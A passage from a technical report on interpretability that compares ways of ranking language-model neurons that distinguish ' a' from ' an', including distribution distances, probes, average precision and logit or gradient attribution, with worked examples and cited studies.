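Ranking neurons by both measures therefore makes sense, with high-WD neurons as candidates for common words and classes, and high-kurtosis neurons as candidates for rarer tokens. Kurtosis requires more care with the data because it depends on fourth powers, so a few extreme values can dominate it. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 universal neurons that respond to the token at the start of a sequence, and neurons like these could fill the top of the kurtosis ranking unless one leaves out the first position.

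## Comparing with probing

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. In the running example, a probe might take the activations of every neuron in a layer and predict whether the current article is " a" or " an". Researchers used probes to rank neurons before they used distances between distributions. The two methods are almost the same calculation for a single neuron, but they differ when a probe can combine several neurons.

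### A distance is the accuracy of a one-neuron probe

Suppose " a" and " an" are equally common, and a classifier predicts " an" whenever a neuron's activation falls in some set of values $S$. It is right on " an" with probability $Q(S)$ and on " a" with probability $1-P(S)$, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[1-P(S)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,Q(S) = \frac{1 + Q(S) - P(S)}{2}.$$

The best classifier is the one that makes $Q(S)-P(S)$ as large as possible. If $S$ has to be everything above a threshold, or everything below it, that maximum is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. If $S$ can be any set, it is the total variation. Therefore

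$$\text{best single threshold} = \frac{1+\mathrm{KS}}{2}, \qquad \text{best classifier of any shape} = \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

For neuron A of the three-neuron example, both distances are 0.68, so the best possible accuracy is 84 percent. Guessing would get 50 percent.

| | Best single threshold | Best classifier of any shape | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 84% | 84% | 84% |
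| Neuron B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Neuron C | 70% | 91% | 50% |

Ranking neurons by either distance is therefore the same as training a separate probe on each neuron and ranking the probes by accuracy. The overlap cutoff of 0.40 in the language-neuron study accepts a neuron only if a probe on it could tell the languages apart at least 80 percent of the time. Jensen-Shannon divergence has a similar meaning for probes that output probabilities. The lowest average log loss such a probe can reach is one bit minus the divergence, which is 0.51 bits for neuron A. Wasserstein-1 and energy distance do not correspond to accuracy in this way.

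The last column of the table shows that the training method also affects accuracy. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, also uses a single threshold, but it is trained to maximise likelihood instead of accuracy. Neuron C has the same mean activation on both tokens, so the weight that maximises likelihood is zero. The probe's output then doesn't depend on the neuron, although a simple threshold on its activation would give 70 percent accuracy.

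The formulas need adjusting when one token is more common than the other. If " a" is eight times as common as " an", always predicting " a" is right 89 percent of the time, and the best threshold on neuron A reaches only 92 percent. Neuron B would add almost nothing. Averaging the accuracy on " a" with the accuracy on " an" makes both formulas true at any frequency.

### A probe can use a neuron that isn't selective

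In another invented example, neuron H's activation is a signal (0 on " a" and 2 on " an") plus noise with a standard deviation of 4. Neuron J's activation on each occurrence is just H's noise on that occurrence.

| | Neuron H | Neuron J | H minus J |
|---|---|---|---|
| " a", when the noise is 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| " an", when the noise is 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| " a", when the noise is −6 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| " an", when the noise is −6 | −4 | −6 | 2 |
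| Best accuracy | 60% | 50% | 100% |

Neuron J has identical distributions on the two tokens, so it scores zero on every distance. A linear probe still gives J as much weight as H, with the opposite sign, because subtracting J from H removes their shared noise and leaves the signal. The noise could be anything that affects both neurons, such as the topic or formality of the text.

Real neurons rarely share all their noise. If both have normally distributed noise with correlation $\rho$, and H's means are $d$ standard deviations apart, the best linear combination separates the tokens by

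$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

With $d = 0.5$, the accuracy rises from 60 percent to 61 percent when the correlation is 0.5, to 72 percent when it is 0.9, and to 85 percent when it is 0.97. J helps much only when the correlation is strong, but there may well be a strongly correlated partner among the 14,336 neurons in one of Llama's layers.

J is not token-selective by the definition used here, but it may still be involved in distinguishing the articles. A neuron in a later layer can do the same subtraction as the probe, and if one does, ablating J will damage the model's handling of articles. Choosing which neurons to ablate from a ranking by distance would leave J out.

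A linear probe also misses some combinations of neurons. If two neurons always have the same sign on " a" and opposite signs on " an", with each sign equally likely, then neither neuron alone separates the tokens, and no weighted sum of the two separates them well. A nonlinear classifier would find the pattern easily.

### A selective neuron can get little weight

Redundancy causes the opposite mismatch, where a selective neuron gets a low weight. Suppose A and B have independent noise, and each neuron is measured in units of its within-token standard deviation. A logistic regression then gives A a weight of 2.0 and B a weight of 0.5. If the layer has ten identical copies of A, their weights must still add up to 2.0. The usual L2 penalty on the sum of squared weights is smallest when the copies share this total equally, so each gets 0.2. A ranking by weight then puts B above every copy of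 A, even though A separates the articles far better.

An L1 penalty, on the sum of absolute weights, doesn't favor sharing weight among similar neurons, so it tends to keep whichever of ten nearly identical neurons best fits the training data and set the others to zero. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) therefore combined L1 and L2 penalties (an elastic net), so that groups of related neurons could keep some weight alongside individual ones. In that work, information about verbs was spread over many neurons, and information about interjections over fewer. Lower layers had more neurons specialised in words, and higher layers had more specialised in syntax.

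A ranking by distance gives all ten copies the same high score. This is better for listing selective neurons but worse for choosing a short list that contains as much information as possible.

Large probes also need more data. With 100 occurrences of each article and 14,336 neurons, a linear probe can almost always fit the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new text is worth reporting. Chance can also inflate a distance, but only because one picks the best of many neurons, which is simple to correct for.

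### Sparse probing

A $k$-sparse probe can use at most $k$ neurons, so it falls between a one-neuron probe and a whole-layer probe. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained $k$-sparse probes for more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people. They used the activations after the GELU in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

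Finding the best $k$ neurons is hard because a layer has so many possible subsets. One of their methods trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains, and repeats until only $k$ are left. Another finds the optimal subset and proves it is optimal, but this is feasible only for small $k$. Both methods first keep only the neurons with the largest difference in means. Neuron J has no such difference, so this step would probably remove both it and neuron C. The proof of optimality covers only the remaining neurons.

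Probing with $k=1$ found neurons for whole contexts, such as French text or code in the language Go. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Such cases were found by comparing a neuron's activation distributions on the same token in different contexts, the reverse of comparing two tokens in the same context. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model but only 0.2 percent in the largest, and barely affected the loss on other text. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, though the number changed little for parts of speech and compound words.

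Their results also show how much a probe's score depends on the negative examples. A probe for the titles of research papers found a neuron with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to affect the score. Ranking a neuron's activations on one token against those on all other tokens has the same weakness, because rare tokens barely affect the result.

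Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe can miss important neurons if they duplicate ones it has already chosen. Their remedy is to remove the chosen neurons and repeat the search as often as necessary. Ranking neurons by distance doesn't require these repeated searches.

### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

Researchers commonly rank neurons with a probe and then judge the ranking by the same probe's accuracy when it uses only the top $k$ neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) object in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that high accuracy may be due to either a good ranking or a good classifier.

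They separated the two by giving each classifier the other's ranking. One classifier was linear and ranked units by weight. The other assumed normal distributions and built its ranking greedily, adding at each step the unit that improved the classification most. A greedy ranking can find neuron J once it has chosen H. They also introduced the "probeless" ranking, which uses differences in mean activation and no classifier, and included random and reversed rankings as controls. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in each of two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R. As in several of the studies above, the units were from the hidden state, not MLP neurons.

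In almost half of the combinations in M-BERT, every ranking did better than random order, and random order did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier was with its own best units, and sometimes it was the other way round. With small sets of units, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. Judging the rankings by each method's own accuracy would have led to the wrong conclusion.

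Ranking by distance avoids part of this problem because it uses the distance itself as the score instead of training a classifier. The problem returns if one then trains a probe on the top 20 neurons to validate the list. That probe should be compared with the same probe trained on 20 random neurons.

The Gaussian classifier also tended to memorise. To detect this, Antverg and Belinkov used a control task in which each word type gets a random label, and subtracted accuracy on this task from accuracy on the real one. (The probing literature calls this difference "selectivity", but this report uses the word differently.) The control doesn't work for a single pair of current tokens, such as " a" and " an", because random labels either give both tokens the same label or recreate the original task, possibly with the labels swapped. A control for this case has to shuffle the labels of individual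 occurrences instead.

Their other objection is that a probe finds information the model encodes, whether or not the model uses it. When they changed the top units of each ranking, they found that the probeless ranking tended more than either probe's to pick units the model uses, although it did not do especially well at classification. This supports simple comparisons of activations, but the probeless score is a raw difference in means, so it favors units with large values. Changing those units may have more effect simply because their values are large. In the language-neuron study, the raw distances did worse than those that ignore size.

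### Average precision

AUROC and Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance measure how well a neuron separates two groups. Average precision measures how well it picks out one group from a larger collection. Sort all the examples from the highest activation to the lowest, and let $y_k$ be 1 if the $k$-th example belongs to the target group and 0 if not. With $n_+$ target examples,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_k y_k\,\frac{y_1+\dots+y_k}{k}.$$

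The fraction is the share of target examples among the top $k$. If three target examples are in positions 1, 3 and 6, the fractions are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the average precision is their mean, 0.72.

*Psychological Concept Neurons* used this score to find neurons for the Big Five personality traits. The data were the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire, each belonging to one trait. For each trait, the study sorted the statements by a neuron's pre-activation at the last token and computed the average precision. In Llama 3 8B, the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each trait were mostly in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19.

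Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on how common the target is. The next table applies it to neuron A, assuming that every token other than " an" has the same distribution as " a":

| Share of " an" among the examples | AUROC | Average precision | Average precision by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| One in nine | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| One in 400 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.0025 |

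The neuron separates the two groups equally well in every row, but in running text most of its high activations would be on other tokens. Average precision is therefore a good score for finding detectors, and it would have exposed the butterfly unit in AlexNet. When it is used to compare two tokens, however, scores from samples with different proportions aren't comparable. It also misses neurons with unusually low activations on the target, unless one also sorts in the other direction.

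Sixty statements are very few for a search through 458,752 neurons, so some of the selected neurons are probably there by luck. With 12 statements in one group and 48 in the other, the standard deviation of a chance AUROC is 0.09. Even if no neuron distinguished a trait, the 1,000 best for it would have AUROCs above about 0.77.

The interventions in that study changed a probe's predictions more than the model's own output. For a given statement, they raised the activations of neurons for a different trait to their 99th percentile and lowered those for the correct trait to their 1st, changing the top 30 percent of neurons in the layer or model. A probe on the model's internal states then predicted the intended wrong trait more than 80 percent of the time for some traits. Effects on the label the model generated were up to roughly 50 percent, and the label often changed to a trait that was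 neither correct nor intended. An experimenter who checked only the probe would have overestimated the neurons' influence on the output.

### How much choosing the neurons matters

If many neurons each contain a little information about a label, a large enough random set of them will contain a lot. For example, suppose each neuron separates two tokens by a quarter of a standard deviation, and the neurons' noise is independent. One neuron then classifies 55 percent of examples correctly. A probe on 64 neurons is as accurate as neuron A, and a probe on 256 is 98 percent accurate.

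Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, found something like this when they tried to predict whether a model would answer a question falsely. They recorded the neurons at the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the formatting between the question and the model's answer. Their score for a neuron is

$$\left|\,\bar\delta_{\text{false}} - \bar\delta_{\text{true}}\right|\cdot\|w_{\text{down},j}\|,$$

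where $\delta$ is the gate-up product minus the gate's pre-activation and the bars denote averages over questions. This is a difference in means, rescaled by the output weights. They ranked all the neurons in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained linear probes on as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates (4,096 in the Llama model). The table gives each probe's AUROC on held-out questions:

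| Input to the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Low-scoring neurons with high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Final residual stream | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The score is clearly informative, because the lowest-scoring neurons are almost useless. Yet random neurons did slightly better than the highest-scoring ones. A likely reason is that the top neurons largely repeat one another, while a random set is more varied and still contains some good neurons.

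On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons predicted better than random neurons from the same layers at every set size from 4 to 256, and the advantage was largest for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, the selected neurons were better in sets of up to 64 in Mistral and up to 128 in Llama, but not at any size in Qwen. Derogar Odolou and colleagues had chosen the neurons on a third dataset, so the advantage on TriviaQA isn't due to overfitting. The researchers did not change any neurons, so the results concern prediction only.

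Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had reported the same pattern for medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*, using a ranking closer to the one described here. They scored each neuron by its AUROC or one minus its AUROC, whichever was higher. Selected neurons did better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and by 300 there was no difference. Steering the selected neurons changed the model's answers barely more than steering random ones, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage.

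However, part of this signal may reflect the source of the question rather than whether the answer is false. The study combined four sets of questions with very different error rates. One of the models, PMC-LLaMA, answered 75 percent of the medical board questions wrongly but only 7 percent of a set of automatically generated ones. Based on the published counts, a detector that recognised only the source of the question would have an AUROC of 0.76 in that model, and the actual probe had 0.77. For the general-purpose Llama model, the figures are 0.67 and 0.86, so that probe must have detected more than the source. Nearly any few hundred neurons could be used to distinguish multiple-choice questions from yes/no questions, which may be one reason random sets did so well. The NeuroActiSep selection data are better in this respect because they pair each true answer with a false one about the same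 type of fact.

These results mean that, in a search for token-selective neurons, a probe's accuracy on the top few hundred neurons is a poor measure of the ranking's quality, and its accuracy on the top one, four or sixteen is a much better one.

Another way to choose neurons uses no labelled examples at all. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons to serve as detectors of harmful text. They chose them from the passages that activate each neuron most, automatically written descriptions, and readings of what each neuron adds to the model's output, using either a Claude agent or a similarity search. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did.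 (The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), answers common objections to studying single neurons.)

Trained classifiers usually do best, which is unsurprising because they can combine many neurons and adjust to the data. It's more surprising that neurons chosen from descriptions beat keyword search, since lists of top activations can be misleading. Unlike neurons chosen from such lists alone, these were also chosen for what they add to the output.

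### When to use which

Labels are hard to get for harmful text, but token labels come with the text, which shows which token is present and which comes next. Avoiding the need for labels is therefore no advantage in a search for neurons that separate " a" from " an". The choice between comparing distributions and training a probe depends on what one wants to know.

Comparing distributions is better than probing for finding individual neurons that separate two tokens. It scores each neuron separately, so duplicate neurons don't hide one another, and there is no penalty or training procedure to choose. It also keeps the shape of each distribution, which shows whether a neuron's activation is high on " an", low on " an", or far from zero in both directions.

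A probe is better for testing whether a layer contains the information, since the information may be spread over many neurons that are each barely selective. This test is mainly useful for the next token. For the current token, the articles' embeddings already differ, so a whole-layer probe will probably be right nearly every time and we would learn little from its accuracy. A trained classifier is also the better choice when the aim is to detect something as accurately as possible and labelled examples exist.

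It is often useful to compare the best single neuron in a layer, which has an accuracy of $(1+\mathrm{KS})/2$, with sparse probes trained on 2, 4, 16 and 64 neurons using the same text. If the best neuron gets 84 percent and 64 neurons get 85 percent, combining neurons adds little. If the 64 neurons get 99 percent, it is useful to train probes on random sets of 64 as well. If the random sets do equally well, this suggests that the information is spread across many neurons, in which case a short list of selective neurons will leave most of it out.

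One can look for neurons like J by pairing the best neuron with each of the other 14,335 in its layer and training a probe on each pair. These probes are small enough to train quickly. If a partner raises the accuracy a lot even though its own distributions on the two articles are the same, it is a candidate for the intervention tests that ranking by distance would have missed.

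## Comparing with direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution starts from the model's output, unlike a distance or a probe. It takes the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream and calculates how much that vector raises one token's score relative to another's. This requires only the neuron's activation and the model's weights, without training or intervention.

### A neuron's share of the score gap

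The final residual stream $r$ is the sum of the token's embedding, the attention outputs and every neuron's contribution. The final normalisation divides $r$ by a scale $s$, which is its root-mean-square size. (It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which one can absorb into the unembedding vectors.) The gap between the scores of tokens $A$ and $B$ is then

$$\ell_A - \ell_B = \frac{r\cdot(u_A-u_B)}{s}.$$

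Since $r$ is a sum, the gap is a sum too, and neuron $j$'s share of it is

$$c_j = \frac{h_j\;w_{\text{down},j}\cdot(u_A-u_B)}{s}.$$

In a gated model, $h_j$ is the gate-up product. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which studies how the Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions, points out that the split is exact only for a fixed $s$. It also notes that adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is a good reason to use the difference between two scores rather than a single score.

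For a small example, take a residual stream with three coordinates, $u_{\text{an}} = (1,1,0)$, $u_{\text{a}} = (1,-1,0)$ and $s = 2$. The difference between the unembedding vectors is $(0,2,0)$. The three neurons below have activations that barely vary within each kind of position:

| | Neuron K | Neuron L | Neuron M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation before " an" | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Activation before " a" | 0 | 4 | 0 |
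| Output weights | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) |
| Output weights times the difference | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution to the gap before " an" | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Contribution to the gap before " a" | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Neuron K separates the two positions perfectly but writes nothing to either article's score. It may still matter, because a neuron in a later layer can read the third coordinate. Neuron L has the same activation everywhere, so its score is zero under every distance. It multiplies the odds of " an" over " a" by about 7.4 at both positions, so it adds a constant bias towards " an" and doesn't help choose between the articles. Only neuron M both separates the positions and writes to the articles' scores.

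One can combine the two methods by measuring the distance between a neuron's contributions instead of its activations. If $s$ is about the same at both kinds of position, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the contributions is

$$W_1 \times \frac{|w_{\text{down},j}\cdot(u_A-u_B)|}{s},$$

which is 2.5 for M and zero for K and L. The result is in units of the score gap, so it's comparable across neurons and layers.

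The unembedding vectors of the two articles are appropriate only at the position before the article. At the article itself, one can use the difference between the average unembedding vectors of words that begin with a vowel sound and those that begin with a consonant sound.

### The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

Miller and Neo found their " an" neuron during a 48-hour hackathon in early 2023. They wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between *a* and *an* when it can output only one token at a time. They struggled to find a suitable prompt for GPT-2 Small, so they moved to GPT-2 Large, where a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree gave " an" a probability of 64 percent.

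They first applied the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer and plotted the gap between the scores for " a" and " an". The gap moved towards " a" over the first 30 layers, then jumped towards " an" at the MLP in layer 31.

To test this, they replaced *apple* with *lemon*, so that the model predicted " a", and restored the original activations one piece at a time. The measure was the share of the original gap that came back:

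$$\frac{\text{gap after restoring}-\text{gap with } \textit{lemon}}{\text{gap with } \textit{apple}-\text{gap with } \textit{lemon}}.$$

Restoring the whole MLP in layer 31 recovered 49 percent. Restoring neuron 892 alone recovered 50 percent, so the other neurons in the layer added nothing on balance.

The weights agreed with this. The neuron's output weights had a larger dot product with " an" than with any other token, and no other neuron had a larger dot product with " an". The neuron also promoted "An", " An" and "an". On about 10 million tokens of varied text, " an" was more often the model's top prediction when the neuron's activation was higher, and at the highest activations it always was. (The model ranked " an" first only about 1,500 times, although the token occurred 12,000 times.)

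This is unusually good evidence for a single neuron, because three different methods identified it, but the restoring experiment used only one pair of prompts. The plot from the larger dataset shows how often the model predicts " an" at a given activation. It doesn't show how well the neuron's activations before " an" are separated from those before " a", and a large share of the " an" predictions might occur at low activations.

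Miller and Neo also couldn't explain why restoring layer 31 recovered only half the gap when nearly all of the change seemed to happen there. They suggested that a later MLP might push towards " a" in the *lemon* prompt. They didn't find out what activates the neuron either. Its input weights also align with " an", so it may partly amplify a preference for " an" that earlier layers have begun to form.

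When they first searched for more such neurons by weights alone, they found one that seemed to predict " though" but also predicted " however". They then looked for pairs in which the neuron and the token were each other's best match. In the top five pairs, the neuron's activation tracked the token's prediction.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) investigated what activates neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Large and other models. If an attention head's output has a large dot product with a neuron's input weights, the head is helping to activate the neuron. The study used GPT-4 to compare the prompts where a head does this with those where it doesn't. For the articles, the best clue comes from Hanna and Ameisen, who found that in the Qwen-3 models, features for the expected noun activate other features that raise the article's score. Their evidence is about transcoder features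 in other models, so this is only a plausible account of what happens in GPT-2 Large.

### Neurons that lower the score of the token they anticipate

It would be natural to assume that a neuron with high activations before " an" raises the score of " an". Gurnee and colleagues show that the opposite is common near the end of a model. They multiplied each neuron's output weights by the whole unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token in the vocabulary, and found three frequent patterns:

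| Type | Effect on the vocabulary | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | raises a small set of related tokens | years from 1700 to 2050 | high kurtosis, positive skew |
| Suppression neuron | lowers a small set of related tokens | tokens with an opening parenthesis | high kurtosis, negative skew |
| Partition neuron | raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest | tokens with and without a leading space | high variance |

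In five GPT-2 Medium models, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onward, but in the final layers suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models.

The suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that they correct overconfident predictions by earlier neurons. Ranking by distance doesn't separate neurons that suppress the set from neurons that promote it, since both have higher activations before tokens in the set. Computing $c_j$ for the top neurons takes seconds and gives the direction of the direct effect, so it is well worth including.

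Ablation can hide the direction as well. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for neurons in the last MLP layer that strongly affect the prediction of rare tokens. They set one neuron at a time to its mean activation and measured

$$\Delta_j = \operatorname{mean}_t\,\bigl|L_t - L_t^{(j)}\bigr|,$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $L_t^{(j)}$ is the loss with neuron $j$ ablated. Because of the absolute value, a high score means that ablating the neuron changes the loss, in either direction. A neuron whose removal raises the loss by 0.3 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half scores 0.3, though its average effect is zero. The rare-token neurons accordingly include some that boost rare tokens and some that suppress them.

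In Pythia 410M, 1.7 percent of the neurons had clearly more influence than expected from the trend among the others. A follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), found a similar group of about 1 percent in several GPT-2 and Pythia models, but no such group when the researchers measured the loss on more common tokens. This is good evidence that a few neurons matter disproportionately for rare tokens as a class, but not that any of them is selective for a particular token. Some may shift every prediction towards or away from the tokens' overall frequencies. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons that do this in Pythia 410M.

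### What attribution misses

Holding $s$ fixed misses the effect of any neuron that works by changing $s$. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model. Its output weight vector was among the longest in the model, yet its direct effect varied less across the vocabulary than that of any other neuron. When they raised its activation, the normalisation scale rose and the model became less certain, while the ranking of the true next token hardly changed. Suppose $r\cdot(u_{\text{an}}-u_{\text{a}})$ is 6 and $s$ is 2, so the logit gap is 3 and the odds of " an" over " a" are about 20 to 1. If such a neuron raises $s$ to 3, the gap shrinks to 2 and the odds fall to about 7 to 1, but direct attribution would assign the neuron a contribution of nearly zero.

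A bigger omission is that direct logit attribution ignores a neuron's effects through later layers. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes "value neurons", which write information about the predicted token, from "query neurons", which help activate the value neurons. Direct attribution finds the value neurons. The paper finds query neurons by taking the dot product of an earlier neuron's output with a value neuron's input weights. Neuron K could be a query neuron. In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects had considerably smaller total effects when experimenters patched them and let later layers respond.

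Later layers can also remove what a component writes. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-layer model in which six attention heads in the third layer together remove about 91 percent of the output of one first-layer head. The direct contributions of the writing head and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70, so anyone looking at the writing head alone would overestimate its net effect.

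Janiak and colleagues then built prompts to expose the problem. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head's attributed contribution favors " bottom" over " top". But when they fed the head unrelated text instead, this contribution stayed the same, so it couldn't have come from anything in the prompt. Like neuron L, the head has a contribution that hardly depends on the input. Comparing its contributions on different prompts reveals this, which is a good argument for using attribution and distributions together. Janiak and colleagues likewise recommend varying the correct next token and adding patching experiments. Their evidence covers one head in a very small model, and it is still unclear whether later layers erase individual neurons' outputs as thoroughly.

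Early layers are harder to interpret for a related reason. Miller and Neo applied the unembedding to an intermediate state, a method known as the logit lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this method assumes the state is already in the form the output layer expects, and that early layers tend to give diffuse predictions. The formula for $c_j$ is arithmetically correct at any depth, because the neuron's vector stays in the sum. But early in the model, the vector is mainly an input to later layers, and its dot product with " an" may be incidental.

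The result also depends on which unembedding vectors are compared. A neuron that raises " an" and " a" equally contributes nothing to the gap between them, though it may be the reason the model predicts an article at all. Comparing " an" with " the" would reveal its effect. *IG-Lens* (2026) stresses that contributions add up in scores, not in probabilities, and proposes a method whose contributions do add up in probabilities. In a choice between two tokens, a contribution of 2 raises a probability of 50 percent to 88 percent, but a probability of 98 percent only to 99.7 percent.

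### How reading and writing relate at different depths

Gerstner and Schütze compared what neurons read with what they write by measuring the cosine similarity between their input and output weights in 12 gated models, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

To see what the similarity means, suppose a neuron's up weights and output weights are the same unit vector, and ignore normalisation. If the residual stream has a component $c$ along that vector and the gate activation is 0.5, the neuron adds $0.5c$, increasing the component to $1.5c$. If the output weights point the opposite way, the component shrinks to $0.5c$. Gerstner and Schütze call the first behaviour enrichment and the second depletion. They use the terms "conditional enrichment" and "conditional depletion" when the gate weights point in an unrelated direction, because whether the neuron acts then depends on something other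 than $c$.

In all 12 models, the median similarity between up weights and output weights was positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote in a direction similar or opposite to one they read, with a cosine of 0.5 as the cutoff. In layers 7 to 11, the share reached half. More than 80 percent of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons.

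This fits the change from prediction neurons to suppression neurons, since both findings describe late neurons that work against what is already there. As a rough guide to neurons in a ranking, one from the middle of a gated model that responds to a coming " an" is more likely to strengthen that prediction, while one from the last few layers may well weaken it. This doesn't apply to older designs. In GPT-2, neurons with opposite input and output weights occur mostly in early layers, and the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in the first half of the OPT models mostly suppress their own tokens.

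However, many gate and up weights are nearly perpendicular and still respond to the same thing. For example, if $w_{\text{gate}} = (1,0)$ and $w_{\text{up}} = (0,1)$, each has a cosine of about 0.7 with a token in the direction $(1,1)$, although their cosine with each other is zero. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It makes the neuron more precise, because the product of its gate and up inputs is strongly positive only when both are positive. One neuron in OLMo-7B double-checks for "well", and its largest activation was on "Oh" when the next word was "well".

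### Multiplying activation by effect

The newer methods try to include effects through later layers by using a gradient instead of the direct effect. The gradient measures how much the output would change, through all paths, if the neuron's activation increased slightly. Multiplying it by the activation, or by a difference in activation, estimates the neuron's effect on the prediction.

Arora and colleagues applied this to subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs such as *The parents* and *The parent*. If $h_j$ and $h_j'$ are a neuron's activations on the two inputs and $m$ is the gap between the plural and singular verbs' scores, the neuron's attribution is

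$$(h_j - h_j')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}.$$

A distance between distributions summarises the difference in brackets, and the gradient converts that difference into an effect. Ordinary gradients are unreliable in deep models, so Arora and colleagues compute this one in a simplified copy of the model, which keeps the attention patterns, normalisation scales and nonlinear part of the SiLU function fixed at their values on that input.

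They selected neurons on 300 pairs for each of four sentence templates and tested them on 40 others. In one test, they set all other neurons to their mean and checked whether the verb gap remained. In the other, they set only the selected neurons to their mean and checked whether the gap vanished. On the order of 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests, counting the same neuron at two positions as two. Integrated gradients, an older method, did worse and needed ten backward passes through the model instead of one.

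A study from November 2026 compares activation with effect directly. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together. For each of ten million prompts, they picked the five neurons in each layer with the highest

$$\left|h_j\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_j}\right|,$$

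where $\hat y$ is the model's top prediction, and grouped neurons that were often picked together. A group explained a prompt if it passed three tests in at least one layer. Zeroing the group had to change the prediction substantially, zeroing all the layer's MLP neurons had to do so too, and zeroing all of them except the group had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged. (A few neurons that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts stayed on in the last two tests.)

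In a smaller experiment, they repeated the search with other scores. The percentages are the share of 852,263 prompts that at least one group explained:

| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation times length of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
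| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Groups with shuffled members | 2.91% |

The activation-only scores did slightly worse than the shuffled groups. The shuffled groups are a stronger baseline than random neurons, though, because they consist of neurons that the gradient score had already picked. The tests also favor activation times gradient, which estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron.

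More importantly, none of these scores measures a distance between two tokens. A neuron with the same large activation on every prompt would rank high here but have a distance of zero. The standardised activation comes closest, since it measures how unusual a value is for the neuron, but it doesn't compare the prompt with a matched alternative. The results therefore suggest that large activations are not necessarily important, but they don't test ranking by distance. They also cast doubt on using the length of the output weights to estimate a neuron's effect, since this improved coverage by only 0.02 percentage points.

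The study's main example is " an" as the current token. Six neurons, spread over layers 2 to 14, promote words that begin with a vowel after " an". On 8,000 prompts ending in " an", zeroing these six neurons changed the prediction greatly, with a median relative entropy of 4.99 between the original and new predictions. Zeroing six random neurons changed almost nothing. When Shilov and colleagues instead kept the six and zeroed nearly all of the other roughly 86,000 MLP neurons in those layers, the median was only 0.053. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial".

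Later layers could still have read the article from its embedding, but they evidently couldn't make up for the loss. Within the group, though, the neurons replace one another easily. Shilov and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts with the other MLP neurons in the six layers zeroed:

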